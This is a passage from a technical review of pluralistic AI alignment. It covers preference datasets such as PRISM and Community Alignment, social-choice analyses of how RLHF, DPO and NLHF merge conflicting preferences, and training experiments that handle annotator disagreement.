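One model asked for variety was more useful here than 21 models answering independently. This is probably because the judge often had no basis for choosing between responses that expressed similar values, and the researchers broke ties arbitrarily, so many labels were noise. The gains extended to most of the other methods and to a larger model. But when the researchers showed the small model ten examples instead of training it, the deliberately different examples gave a win rate of 42.8% for survival values, below the 49.4% from PRISM's original responses.

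This experiment used no human preferences. The same judge labelled the training data and marked the results, so the comparison of the three sets is fair, but it doesn't show that people with traditional values would like the trained model. A model asked for diverse values may also express them more bluntly than a person would want. The researchers consider their evidence that ordinary sampling fails stronger than their evidence that the new method works for preferences in general.

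### The Community Alignment dataset

The team used the method to collect 233,319 comparisons during 2025 from annotators in the same five countries, who were separate from the 15,000 people in the survey. On the first turn, each annotator saw three deliberately different responses and one ordinary one. On later turns, all four were deliberately different. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses both this dataset and PRISM, and points out that the variety in responses came from one model in this dataset and from 21 in PRISM.

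| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, in five countries |
| Language | 99% English | 66% of comparisons not in English |
| Prompts | Written by participants | Some written by annotators, some from a fixed list |
| Judgement | Score for each response | Choice of the best of four |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Several people on the same prompt | Not by design | At least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts |
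| Written feedback | On each conversation | On 44% of comparisons |

Because the prompts are repeated, researchers can see how a group divides over the same four responses, and the longer histories should help with the problem that Chen and colleagues encountered in PRISM. PRISM may still be better for studying political disagreement, because it invited participants to discuss controversial subjects. The instructions for generating Community Alignment's fixed prompts excluded politics, health and human rights, although annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts.

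Recruitment was difficult even at $28 to $90 an hour. The team aimed to match the people who use generative AI in each country, not the whole population. Many annotators over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. In India, 69% of annotators were men, and about 82% had finished at least a post-secondary course. All annotators needed some English because the instructions and written explanations were in English. The dataset is multilingual, but people who speak only Hindi or Portuguese are largely missing.

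To reduce the imbalance, the team recruited a second wave and selected a subset of 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity were close to their targets. They avoid calling this subset representative because it does not match on education. The same caution applies to PRISM's British and American samples, which match the census on the same three traits but consist of people who take paid online tasks in English. Judging by the PluriHarms ratings, such traits may explain little of the disagreement between people.

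Other researchers have begun to use the two datasets. *MixDPO* (2026) uses both to test a training method that allows for differences in preference strength, and *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses PRISM to build reward models for particular countries. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) turns some of PRISM's unguided conversations into speech to compare ratings of text and audio.

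### Existing surveys and simulated people

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out that over 65% of PRISM's participants are white and that Community Alignment covers few non-Western countries. They also argue that both datasets mainly record people's reactions to chatbot answers, and that these reactions mix values with tastes in style. They start instead from the Integrated Values Survey, which interviewed nationally representative samples in 92 countries. They used language models to turn the answers of 2,000 respondents from 20 of those countries into about 500,000 artificial preference pairs.

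The team trained a separate Llama model for each of five countries and compared its answers to everyday dilemmas with that country's scores in another survey. The training narrowed the gap between the two by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Training on Community Alignment brought moderate gains for India and none for Brazil. The respondents in the other survey were middle managers, so their scores are an imperfect standard for a whole country.

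People in India and Brazil also compared responses from the two kinds of model and judged which was more typical of values in their country. They chose the model trained on PLURAL 62% of the time in India, but only 52% of the time in Brazil, which is no different from chance. Someone can recognise an answer as typical and still want a different one, and Community Alignment's survey suggests that many people would.

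The method also relies on stated preferences in an especially indirect way. It treats a respondent's view on obedience in children as a preference between two pieces of advice that the respondent never read. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such general views may carry over in part, but they can't show whether the respondent would have found either answer too long, too preachy or irrelevant.

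Simulating participants has similar limits, because a simulation can get the average right and still be wrong about most individuals. In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it hold its own conversations with the four models. GPT-4o recovered the overall order of the models but picked the participant's favourite in only 32% of trials, against 25% by chance. When it could read the participant's real conversations, it reached 40%. By comparison, participants' own ratings identified their top-ranked model 69% of the time. Newer models may do better.

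## Mathematical results: what merging conflicting preferences does

Standard training gives each response a single score, however widely a developer recruits raters. When raters disagree, fitting that score combines their preferences by some rule, even if nobody chose it. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, has examined such rules since the 18th century. Since 2023, researchers have used it to work out which rule preference training follows and how badly that rule can serve people.

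The results are proofs, so they apply only where their assumptions hold. Most assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. These assumptions separate the effect of merging preferences from ordinary training errors.

### The voting rule inside the loss

In the Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival that a voter places below it. For comparisons between responses, Siththaranjan and colleagues use an equivalent measure, the average chance of winning:

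$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a\succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of candidate responses and $p(a\succ b)$ is the chance that a randomly chosen person picks $a$ over $b$. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses in exactly this order.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, no small change to a single score $r(a)$ can reduce the loss any further. That condition simplifies to

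$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)$$

The fitted scores therefore reproduce each response's average win rate, even if they mispredict particular match-ups. The right side is the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every response, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published this identity in a 1929 paper on calculating tournament results. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO follows the same rule. The higher a response's Borda count, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the starting model.

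The Borda count can pass over a Condorcet winner, a candidate that beats every rival in a majority vote. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Across all pairs, red wins seven individual comparisons, blue six and green two. Training would favour red, although three of the five people prefer blue to both alternatives.

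Whether that is a fault depends on what one wants from a compromise. Two people put blue last, but nobody puts red last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours widely acceptable responses over polarising ones, which critics see as a bias towards blandness. They also point out that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. This step looks like data cleaning, but it changes the rule to one that ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which would put blue first.

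### A mild majority and a strong minority

Average utility is a different standard, which counts how much each person benefits. Suppose response A is worth 0.4 and response B 0.5 to 80% of users, while A is worth 1.0 and B 0.1 to the other 20%. A has the higher average, 0.52 against 0.42. But if everyone always picks their favourite, B wins 80% of the choices, which makes it the Borda winner, because with only two responses the Borda winner is the one chosen more often.

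The outcome can change if people sometimes pick the response that is worse for them. Let each person follow their own Bradley–Terry model and choose A over B with probability $\sigma\big(\lambda(u(A)-u(B))\big)$, where $u$ is that person's utility. The sensitivity $\lambda$ measures how reliably people pick what is better for them.

| How people choose | B's share of choices | Response with the higher score |
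|---|---|---|
| Always their favourite | 80% | B |
| Sensitivity 10 | 58% | B |
| Sensitivity 1 | 48% | A |

At a sensitivity of 1, members of the majority choose B 2.5 percentage points more often than chance, and members of the minority choose A 21 points more often. The minority's margin is over eight times as large, which more than makes up for being outnumbered four to one. At a sensitivity of 10, the margins are 23 points for the majority and 50 for the minority. The minority's margin is now only about twice the majority's, because the minority already chooses A almost every time and its margin can't grow further. A ranks first below a sensitivity of about 5, and B ranks first above it.

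Noisy choices thus carry information about the intensity of preferences, because people choose the option they like less more rarely when the gap in utility is larger. For small differences $d$ in utility, $\sigma(\lambda d)$ is close to $\tfrac{1}{2} + \lambda d/4$, so averaging people's choices nearly averages their utilities. If everyone always picked their favourite, a gap of 0.9 would produce the same data as a gap of 0.1. Noise from annotators who misclick at a fixed rate or have no opinion, however, carries no information about intensity.

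Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, even though the wealthy majority's preference is mild and the poorer students' need is strong. The Borda count has this effect because it replaces a response's utility to each person with its percentile among the candidates. A person's top choice therefore counts the same whether it is slightly better than the rest or could change that person's life.

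Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda and average-utility rankings match if people's departures from the average are independent random noise with the same distribution for every response. This condition fits people whose judgments vary randomly better than it fits people who consistently disagree with each other. But in general, no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

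### Rankings that depend on the alternatives

A response's Borda count also depends on what people compare it with. All five people in the colour example prefer red to green, so green cannot win. But if green were removed, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Adding a near-copy can change the result too. If the list also included navy and everyone ranked it just below blue, blue would win 11 comparisons and red nine.

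Near-copies are common because repeated samples from one model differ mostly in wording. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, so that ten paraphrases count for little more than one. The developer must still decide when two responses count as similar.

How often responses are compared can also affect their ranking. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one response's share of the comparison data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. To see how often this might happen with real opinions, they took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much different political groups valued each answer, and varied how often the answers were compared with each other. The ranking could change in 20% of questions, and the top answer in 9%. For half of the questions where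 a change was possible, a moderate shift in the comparison data was enough.

Four in five rankings therefore never changed, which is fairly reassuring. However, the data were survey answers such as "very likely" and "somewhat likely", not chatbot responses, and the utilities came from a model of how people choose.

### Unanimous preferences that training reverses

If everyone prefers one response to another, the Borda count ranks it higher. Real reward models may not guarantee even this, because they score every response with the same parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proved this for reward models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features, with learned weights.

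Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure using a case with a single annotator, shown here with numbers added. Each response has two features, and the annotator values the second ten times as much as the first. Response $a$ has features (1, 0), $b$ has (0, 0) and $c$ has (−0.01, 0.01), so the annotator prefers $a$ to $c$ and $c$ to $b$. The reward model has a limited total weight to divide between the features. Two of the three comparisons involve $a$, which differs from the other responses mainly on the first feature, so that feature gets nearly all the weight. The fitted model then scores $c$ below $b$, although the annotator prefers $c$.

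With several annotators, the weights need no explicit limit. Large score differences fit the data poorly when people disagree, so disagreement itself limits the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that richer reward models don't remove the problem. For polynomials of any fixed degree, and for simple neural networks of any fixed width of at least two with suitably bounded parameters, some set of preferences still produces the failure.

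Large groups of annotators rarely all agree, so the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. There, a response could be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still score higher. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common in large reward models, whose features also change during training. Hollender and Kraiczy find that spreading comparisons evenly across all directions of difference restores the guarantee for the simplest reward models, though this method can still go against the majority.

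Changing the voting rule removes some defects but not all. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's impossibility theorem to RLHF. With three or more options, every non-dictatorial way of merging rankings must sometimes override a unanimous preference, let an irrelevant option affect the order of two others, or fail to produce a consistent ranking. *Differential Voting* (2026) therefore treats the choice of training loss as a deliberate choice of voting rule, since different losses implement different rules.

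### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does without a single score. It looks for a model whose responses hold up against those of any rival model:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. In the colour example, the solution is to always answer blue. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, each response loses to another, and the solution is to give each one a third of the time. Social choice theorists call such a solution a maximal lottery. There are too many possible responses to list, so developers approximate the maximal lottery by training a model against versions of itself.

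NLHF follows majority preferences, which does not help the minority in the two-group example. At a sensitivity of 10, B wins 58% of comparisons, so NLHF would give everyone B, as RLHF would with no KL penalty.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss. The distortion of a method $f$ is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations $\mathcal{D}$:

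$$\mathrm{dist}(f) = \sup_{\mathcal{D}}\; \frac{\max_{\pi}\,\mathrm{AvgUtil}(\pi)}{\mathrm{AvgUtil}(f)}$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, people get half of what they could have had.

The bounds rest on several assumptions. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. Each person chooses by their own Bradley–Terry model, and everyone has the same sensitivity $\lambda$. (Gölz and colleagues write $\beta$ for it, but it is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) The number of comparisons is unlimited. The analysis covers one prompt at a time, and the model can learn any mix of responses within a set distance of the starting model. The main quantity is

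$$D(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\lambda}}{1-e^{-\lambda}}$$

which is close to 1 when $\lambda$ is small and close to $\lambda/2$ when $\lambda$ is large.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on KL divergence | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At most $D(\lambda)^2$, and at least about $\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is large | At least $e^{\Omega(\lambda)}$, meaning exponential growth in $\lambda$ |
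| NLHF | $D(\lambda)$ | $D(\lambda)$ |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least $D(\lambda)$ | At least $D(\lambda)$ |

If people choose their worst response over their best only 1% of the time, $\lambda$ is about 4.6 and $D(\lambda)$ is about 2.34, so NLHF always achieves at least 43% of the best possible average. With no limit on KL divergence, the proven minimum for RLHF is about 18%.

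The last row of the table applies to every method, because different populations can produce identical data. For example, at the same sensitivity, 2.3% of people might get a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from the others, while the remaining 97.7% get nothing from the special response and 0.01 from each of the others. People's choices then split 50–50 between any two responses, so the data give no information about which response is special, even though its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other. No method can do better than picking at random, and when there are many responses, a random pick will almost always miss the special one.

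NLHF reaches this limit because its model at least ties with every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues bound each win rate above and below by straight-line functions of average utility, so two models that tie can't be too far apart in average utility.

The exponential result for RLHF comes from a more contrived case. Annotators almost always compare either response A or response B with a third, C, which the starting model hardly ever writes. Most people like C best and get a little value from A and none from B, but a tiny minority loves B. Because of that minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does, so B gets a higher score than A. The limit on KL divergence keeps the model from learning to write C, so training moves it towards B, which almost nobody wants.

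This example requires a large mismatch between the responses people compare and the ones the model writes. It is not yet known how bad RLHF can be without that mismatch, so the result is a better argument against reusing comparisons of other models' responses than against RLHF in general. If the pairs people compare are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited at any sensitivity.

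The worst case is also a poor guide to the typical one. In the two-group example at a sensitivity of 10, $D(\lambda)$ is 5 and its square is 25, but choosing B over A loses only a factor of 1.24. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) measured distortion using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. It simulated one comparison per person, with everyone always choosing the coffee they rated higher, a setting in which the theory guarantees nothing. Among six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, the worst-served group in each run had an average distortion of 1.28 under NLHF.

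That average loss is modest, but serving every coffee equally often gave a better figure, 1.12. NLHF raised average utility for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. A method that took group membership into account reached 1.08, but it requires the system to know which groups a user belongs to, and Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups after seeing some of the data. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than choosing among the responses a language model could write, so although the experiment shows that large losses are not inevitable, they may still be common in chatbots.

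### What linking answers to people makes possible

Many of these limits arise because annotators are anonymous, so Shirali and colleagues ask how much information about the annotators would be enough to recover the ranking by average utility.

Knowing that two judgements came from the same person already helps. Recall the wavering and divided populations that both choose A 73% of the time. If everyone answers twice, 53% of waverers pick A both times, against 73% of the divided population. The difference measures how much people's preferences vary, and Shirali and colleagues use it to correct the DPO loss:

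$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta_u)\big] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u)$$

Here $\Delta_u$ is the difference in value between two responses for person $u$, and $\bar\Delta$ is its average. Standard DPO in effect keeps only the first term on the right. The correction is an approximation, so it improves the result but doesn't guarantee the right ranking.

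With a label from every type of user on every pair, a loss can recover the average exactly. If $n$ equally common types each choose by a Bradley–Terry model and happen to agree, the chance that they agreed on A is

$$\frac{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u)}{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u)+\prod_u \sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big) = \sigma(n\bar\Delta)$$

which depends only on the average. The two-group example amounts to five types, four of which slightly prefer B. At a sensitivity of 10, the differences add up to $4\times(-1)+9=5$, so unanimous verdicts favour A by about 148 to one. But the five types would agree on only about one pair in 190.

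Shirali and colleagues prove that methods like DPO cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types, any loss that reliably finds the best policy must discard every pair on which people disagree. A developer could instead train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores. This uses all the data but costs more, and it requires knowing who belongs to which type. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under some further assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types exist. Such methods require linking each person's comparisons, which is possible with PRISM's pseudonymous IDs but not with anonymous labels.

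### Annotators who misreport

If annotators care how the model turns out, the Borda count gives them a reason to lie. In the colour example, red wins when everyone answers honestly. But if two of the three people who prefer blue falsely say they prefer green to red, red's total falls from seven to five, and blue wins with six.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single strategic annotator can severely degrade an existing method designed for diverse preferences. In the paper's example, the annotator claims to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, which shifts the learned weights enough to push the model away from what everyone else wants.

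They also show that making a method strategyproof, so that nobody can gain by misreporting, can greatly reduce average utility. Under a classic theorem about voting, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. With $k$ annotators, a strategyproof method may therefore deliver only $1/k$ of the best possible average utility in the worst case, or 2% with 50 annotators. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each annotator's preferences separately and taking the median, which one extreme report can't move far. Under extra assumptions, this leaves little to gain from lying, and the result approaches the best possible as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow.

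Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, examine a simpler strategyproof rule, which picks a person at random and follows their preferences. In the two-group example, this rule would give A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, for an average utility of 0.44. Always giving A would yield 0.52, so ensuring honesty this way lowers average utility by 0.08.

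These proofs show only what a determined annotator could do. In practice, a crowdworker who judges a few dozen pairs for a fixed fee has little reason to plan a way to manipulate the result and can't see how others voted. The threat is more plausible when a few people supply most of the data or when members of the public can submit as many judgements as they like.

### Is average utility the right target?

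Much of this research treats average utility as the ideal. One argument for it is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Wojtowicz and colleagues cite. Harsanyi showed that if a society's preferences meet the usual standards of rational choice under risk, and it is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, it must be maximising a weighted sum of their utilities.

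Shirali and colleagues add a more practical argument. Choices reveal only differences in utility, so adding ten to all of one person's utilities would not change their choices. It would not change the ranking of options by average utility either, but it could change the result of a rule that helps whoever is worst off, because that person might no longer count as the worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of utilities avoid this problem. Weighting people equally is then the natural default, though they accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

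The main objection to averaging is that it compares utilities between people, and nobody has a common scale for doing so. In the two-group example, A wins only because the minority's gap of 0.9 counts as nine times the majority's gap of 0.1. If every person's favourite counted as 1 and the other response as 0, B would win by 0.8 to 0.2. The Bradley–Terry assumption doesn't provide a common scale, because it treats more consistent choices as stronger preferences. A decisive person who cares little therefore looks the same as a hesitant person who cares a great deal. Assuming that everyone has the same sensitivity takes it for granted that their utilities are comparable.

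An average can also hide how unequally a response benefits people. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but many people would consider the first fairer. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count limits the influence of strong feelings, which offers some protection against fanatics but also gives less weight to people with urgent needs.

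The case for average utility seems strongest when the stakes are practical and outsiders can judge their size, as with the Pell Grant. A student who misses out on college loses more than one who has to skip a paragraph. The case is weaker for moral and political disputes, where both sides may feel strongly and neither would accept a measurement of who feels more strongly. It is weaker still when annotators have no settled preference, because there may be no utility to average.

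One compromise is to maximise the average while limiting how much any person or group can lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to calculate the result when utilities depend on known features. In the two-group example, suppose no group may end up more than 0.2 below its favourite response. That rules out always giving B, which leaves the minority 0.9 below its favourite, but allows always giving A, which leaves the majority 0.1 below. Someone still has to set the limit and a common scale, whether the developer or the public through a consultation.

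## Training experiments with conflicting feedback

The mathematical results show how badly a merged score can serve people in the worst case. Researchers test how much the handling of disagreement matters in practice by training models on the same feedback in different ways and comparing the results. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, varied who gave the feedback, the rating scale, how conflicting ratings were handled and the training algorithm.

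### Which choices changed the model

The team recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and gender stereotyping, which produced 27,375 ratings. All the responses concerned gender and came from a model without safety filtering, so some were very offensive. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed 85% of the time. This figure overstates their disagreement because "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as different ratings.

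The reported differences between groups also sound larger than they are. According to Ali and colleagues, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Tables in the extended version of the paper (2025) show that the 18% comes from an odds ratio of 0.82. If half of women called a response toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. Black participants' "44% higher" ratings for emotional awareness are also based on an odds ratio. If half of White participants called a response emotionally aware, about 59% of otherwise similar Black participants would.

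The researchers then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' responses for toxicity and emotional awareness on scales from 0 to 1. The two training algorithms were DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

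| What changed | Comparison | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' gender | Women instead of men | Toxicity 0.035 lower |
| Annotators' politics | Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher |
| Annotators' ethnicity | White instead of Black | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher |
| Rating scale | Five points instead of two | Toxicity 0.044 lower |
| Conflicting ratings | All kept, instead of a majority vote | Toxicity 0.084 lower |
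| Conflicting ratings | Averaged, instead of a majority vote | Toxicity 0.071 lower |
| Algorithm | DPO instead of GRPO | Toxicity 0.139 lower, emotional awareness 0.055 higher |

The algorithm mattered most, followed by the treatment of conflicting ratings. The rating scale made about as much difference as the choice of annotators. GRPO depends on scores for new responses that no participant had rated, so its weak result may be due more to those scores than to the algorithm.

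Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 against 0.158), and they conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. Majority voting also leaves about a third as much data, because it gives each response a single label. Neither the lost disagreement nor the lost data is likely to explain the gap, because averaging loses both and still reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating (0.229). It also gives each response a single label, and it turns "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" into "neutral". A likelier explanation is that three people choosing among five options often produce no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. Consistent with this, majority voting did little better than using one randomly chosen person's rating (0.146). Keeping only unanimous responses did worst (0.039), but it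 also discarded about 85% of the responses.

The result for rating scales has a similar limit. The researchers created the two-point ratings by merging five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, rather than by asking people to use a two-point scale. The experiment therefore shows the harm done by discarding detail that people have already given.

Black and conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. GPT-4o-mini assigned those scores, and its standard for emotional awareness may be closer to that of White and liberal participants. Two experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on 50 responses, but their agreement can't settle a question on which whole groups differ. The experiment shows that different groups' feedback produces different models, but the researchers would have to ask each group whether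 the model trained on its feedback suits it.

### Scores with a spread

Another approach records disagreement inside the reward model. In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced alongside their proof about the Borda count, each response gets an average score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. The chance that A beats B becomes

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

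where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve. If people judge a response very differently, it beats some much stronger rivals and loses to some much weaker ones, and a wide spread fits those results best. More data would not remove the spread, because it represents variation between judgements and not uncertainty about the average. It still combines people who waver with people who disagree.

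The researchers tested this on Anthropic's data, in which annotators judged helpfulness in one half and harmlessness in the other. They mixed the halves and hid which instruction each annotator had followed. They then calculated what share of the variation in scores came from the responses themselves:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the mixture. The method detected the conflict without any label that identified it.

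The researchers also tried using the spread on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help. For each jailbreak, they checked whether the reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one. The table shows a version of the method that predicts a probability for each of several score levels instead of a bell curve. Its cautious score is the level that a response's score falls below only 1% of the time.

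| Reward model trained on the mixed data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, using the cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The average of the predicted distribution was a slightly worse guide than an ordinary score, so predicting a distribution did not help by itself. The improvement came from the researchers' decision to rank responses by the low end of the distribution. This makes sense when low scores indicate danger, but it can rank responses poorly when people simply want different things.

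In the two-group example from the mathematical results, A is worth 0.4 to 80% of users and 1.0 to the rest, while B is worth 0.5 to the 80% and 0.1 to the rest. If a reward model learns the correct average and spread for each response (0.52 and 0.24 for A, 0.42 and 0.16 for B) and represents them as bell curves, the cautious scores are about −0.04 for A and 0.05 for B, so B wins. Yet nobody values A below 0.4, while a fifth of users value B at only 0.1. A bell curve extends equally far on both sides of its average, so the minority's high value for A also stretches the curve downward and lowers A's cautious score.

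A more flexible distribution would avoid that error. The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a probability for each possible rating, so it can represent raters who split into two groups. The paper reports gains of 2.9% to 7.4% in general accuracy, but these don't show whether the groups the model predicts exist. Even if the model described both groups perfectly, the developer would still have to choose between A, which has the higher average rating, and B, which would win a majority vote.

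### Finding the pairs that divide people

The conflict in Anthropic's data came from two sets of instructions, but Zhang and colleagues tested a similar reward model on preferences from annotators who disagreed despite following the same instructions. Their model is also trained on the strength of each preference. It treats a gap of less than 0.5 between two responses' scores as a tie, a gap of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. Training then fits the predicted share of each judgment to the share of annotators who gave it. The model should therefore predict a narrow spread of scores when four annotators all choose a tie, and a wide spread when two strongly prefer each response. A Bradley–Terry model would score the two responses equally in both cases.

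They again measured success with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the reward model rates a random divided pair as more divisive than a random undivided one. On MultiPref, the new model scored 0.615 and a standard one 0.458, an improvement of 0.16. The new model predicted individual annotators' choices about as well as the standard one (66.4% against 66.3%). On HelpSteer2, the same method improved AUROC by 0.10, and a model that predicted how many annotators would give each score from one to five did better still, with an AUROC of 0.648.

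These are real gains, but the detector is still weak. If its ratings of divided and undivided pairs follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.615, a developer who accepts false alarms on 20% of undivided pairs will detect about a third of the divided ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divided pairs from training or handling them specially, but at this accuracy the detector seems better suited to choosing which pairs should get more human judgements.

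### Softer labels

Developers can also put disagreement into the training label. Let $h$ be the gap between two responses that DPO implies, and let $m$ be the strength of support for the first, from 0 to 1. The loss for the pair becomes

$$-\big[m\log\sigma(h)+(1-m)\log\sigma(-h)\big]$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(h)=m$. With an ordinary label, $m$ is 1, and a wider gap always reduces the loss. If $m$ is 0.73, the best gap is about 1, and training has no reason to go beyond it. Including every annotator's vote as a separate preference pair has the same effect as setting $m$ to the share of votes.

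*FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate version to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on MultiPref. AUROC rose to 0.81, from 0.75 for standard DPO trained on majority votes, and accuracy on pairs where people agreed rose from 79.5% to 90%. The AUROC figures are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, who tested different pairs. The model's answers to prompts that divided annotators also became more varied, with about 44% of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 23% after standard DPO and 29% before any of this training.

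Pan and colleagues' formula for $m$ gives little weight to the annotator furthest from the consensus, although they say their method better preserves minority preferences. Suppose three of four annotators strongly prefer A and one strongly prefers B. A plain average of the values the paper assigns to their answers is 0.70. The published settings reduce the dissenter's weight from 25% to about 7%, which makes $m$ about 0.83. An even split stays even, so the method mainly affects lone dissenters.

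Most datasets have only one judgement per pair, so Padmakumar and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge each pair ten times to estimate how much people would disagree. Their reward model had to separate the two scores by an extra margin of 1 when all ten judgements agreed and 0 when they split five to five. The correlation with people's guesses about public opinion rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers, but barely changed on prompts with one correct answer. The method costs very little, but ten answers from one model are a poor substitute for answers from ten people. The test also had only 150 pairs, and results got worse on two of its six sources.

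### Protecting the worst-off group

If people fall into distinct groups, a developer can train for whichever group fares worst. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used film reviews to demonstrate the problem with training on a single reward model. They constructed a majority that cared about positive sentiment and a minority that cared about brevity. The resulting language model wrote very positive text and ignored brevity. They also proved a lower limit on how much a group loses under a single reward model. This limit rises as the group gets smaller or its preferences become more distinctive.

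Their remedy needs no record of who belongs to which group. The algorithm starts with several rough reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, refits the reward models and repeats. It then trains the language model for the group with the lowest score:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

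Here $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$.

This rule may not help the group one expects. In the two-group example, always giving A leaves the majority at 0.4 and the minority at 1.0, so the majority is the worse-off group. Without a KL penalty, the rule gives A 40% of the time and B 60%, which leaves both groups at 0.46, a gain of 0.06 for the majority and a loss of 0.54 for the minority.

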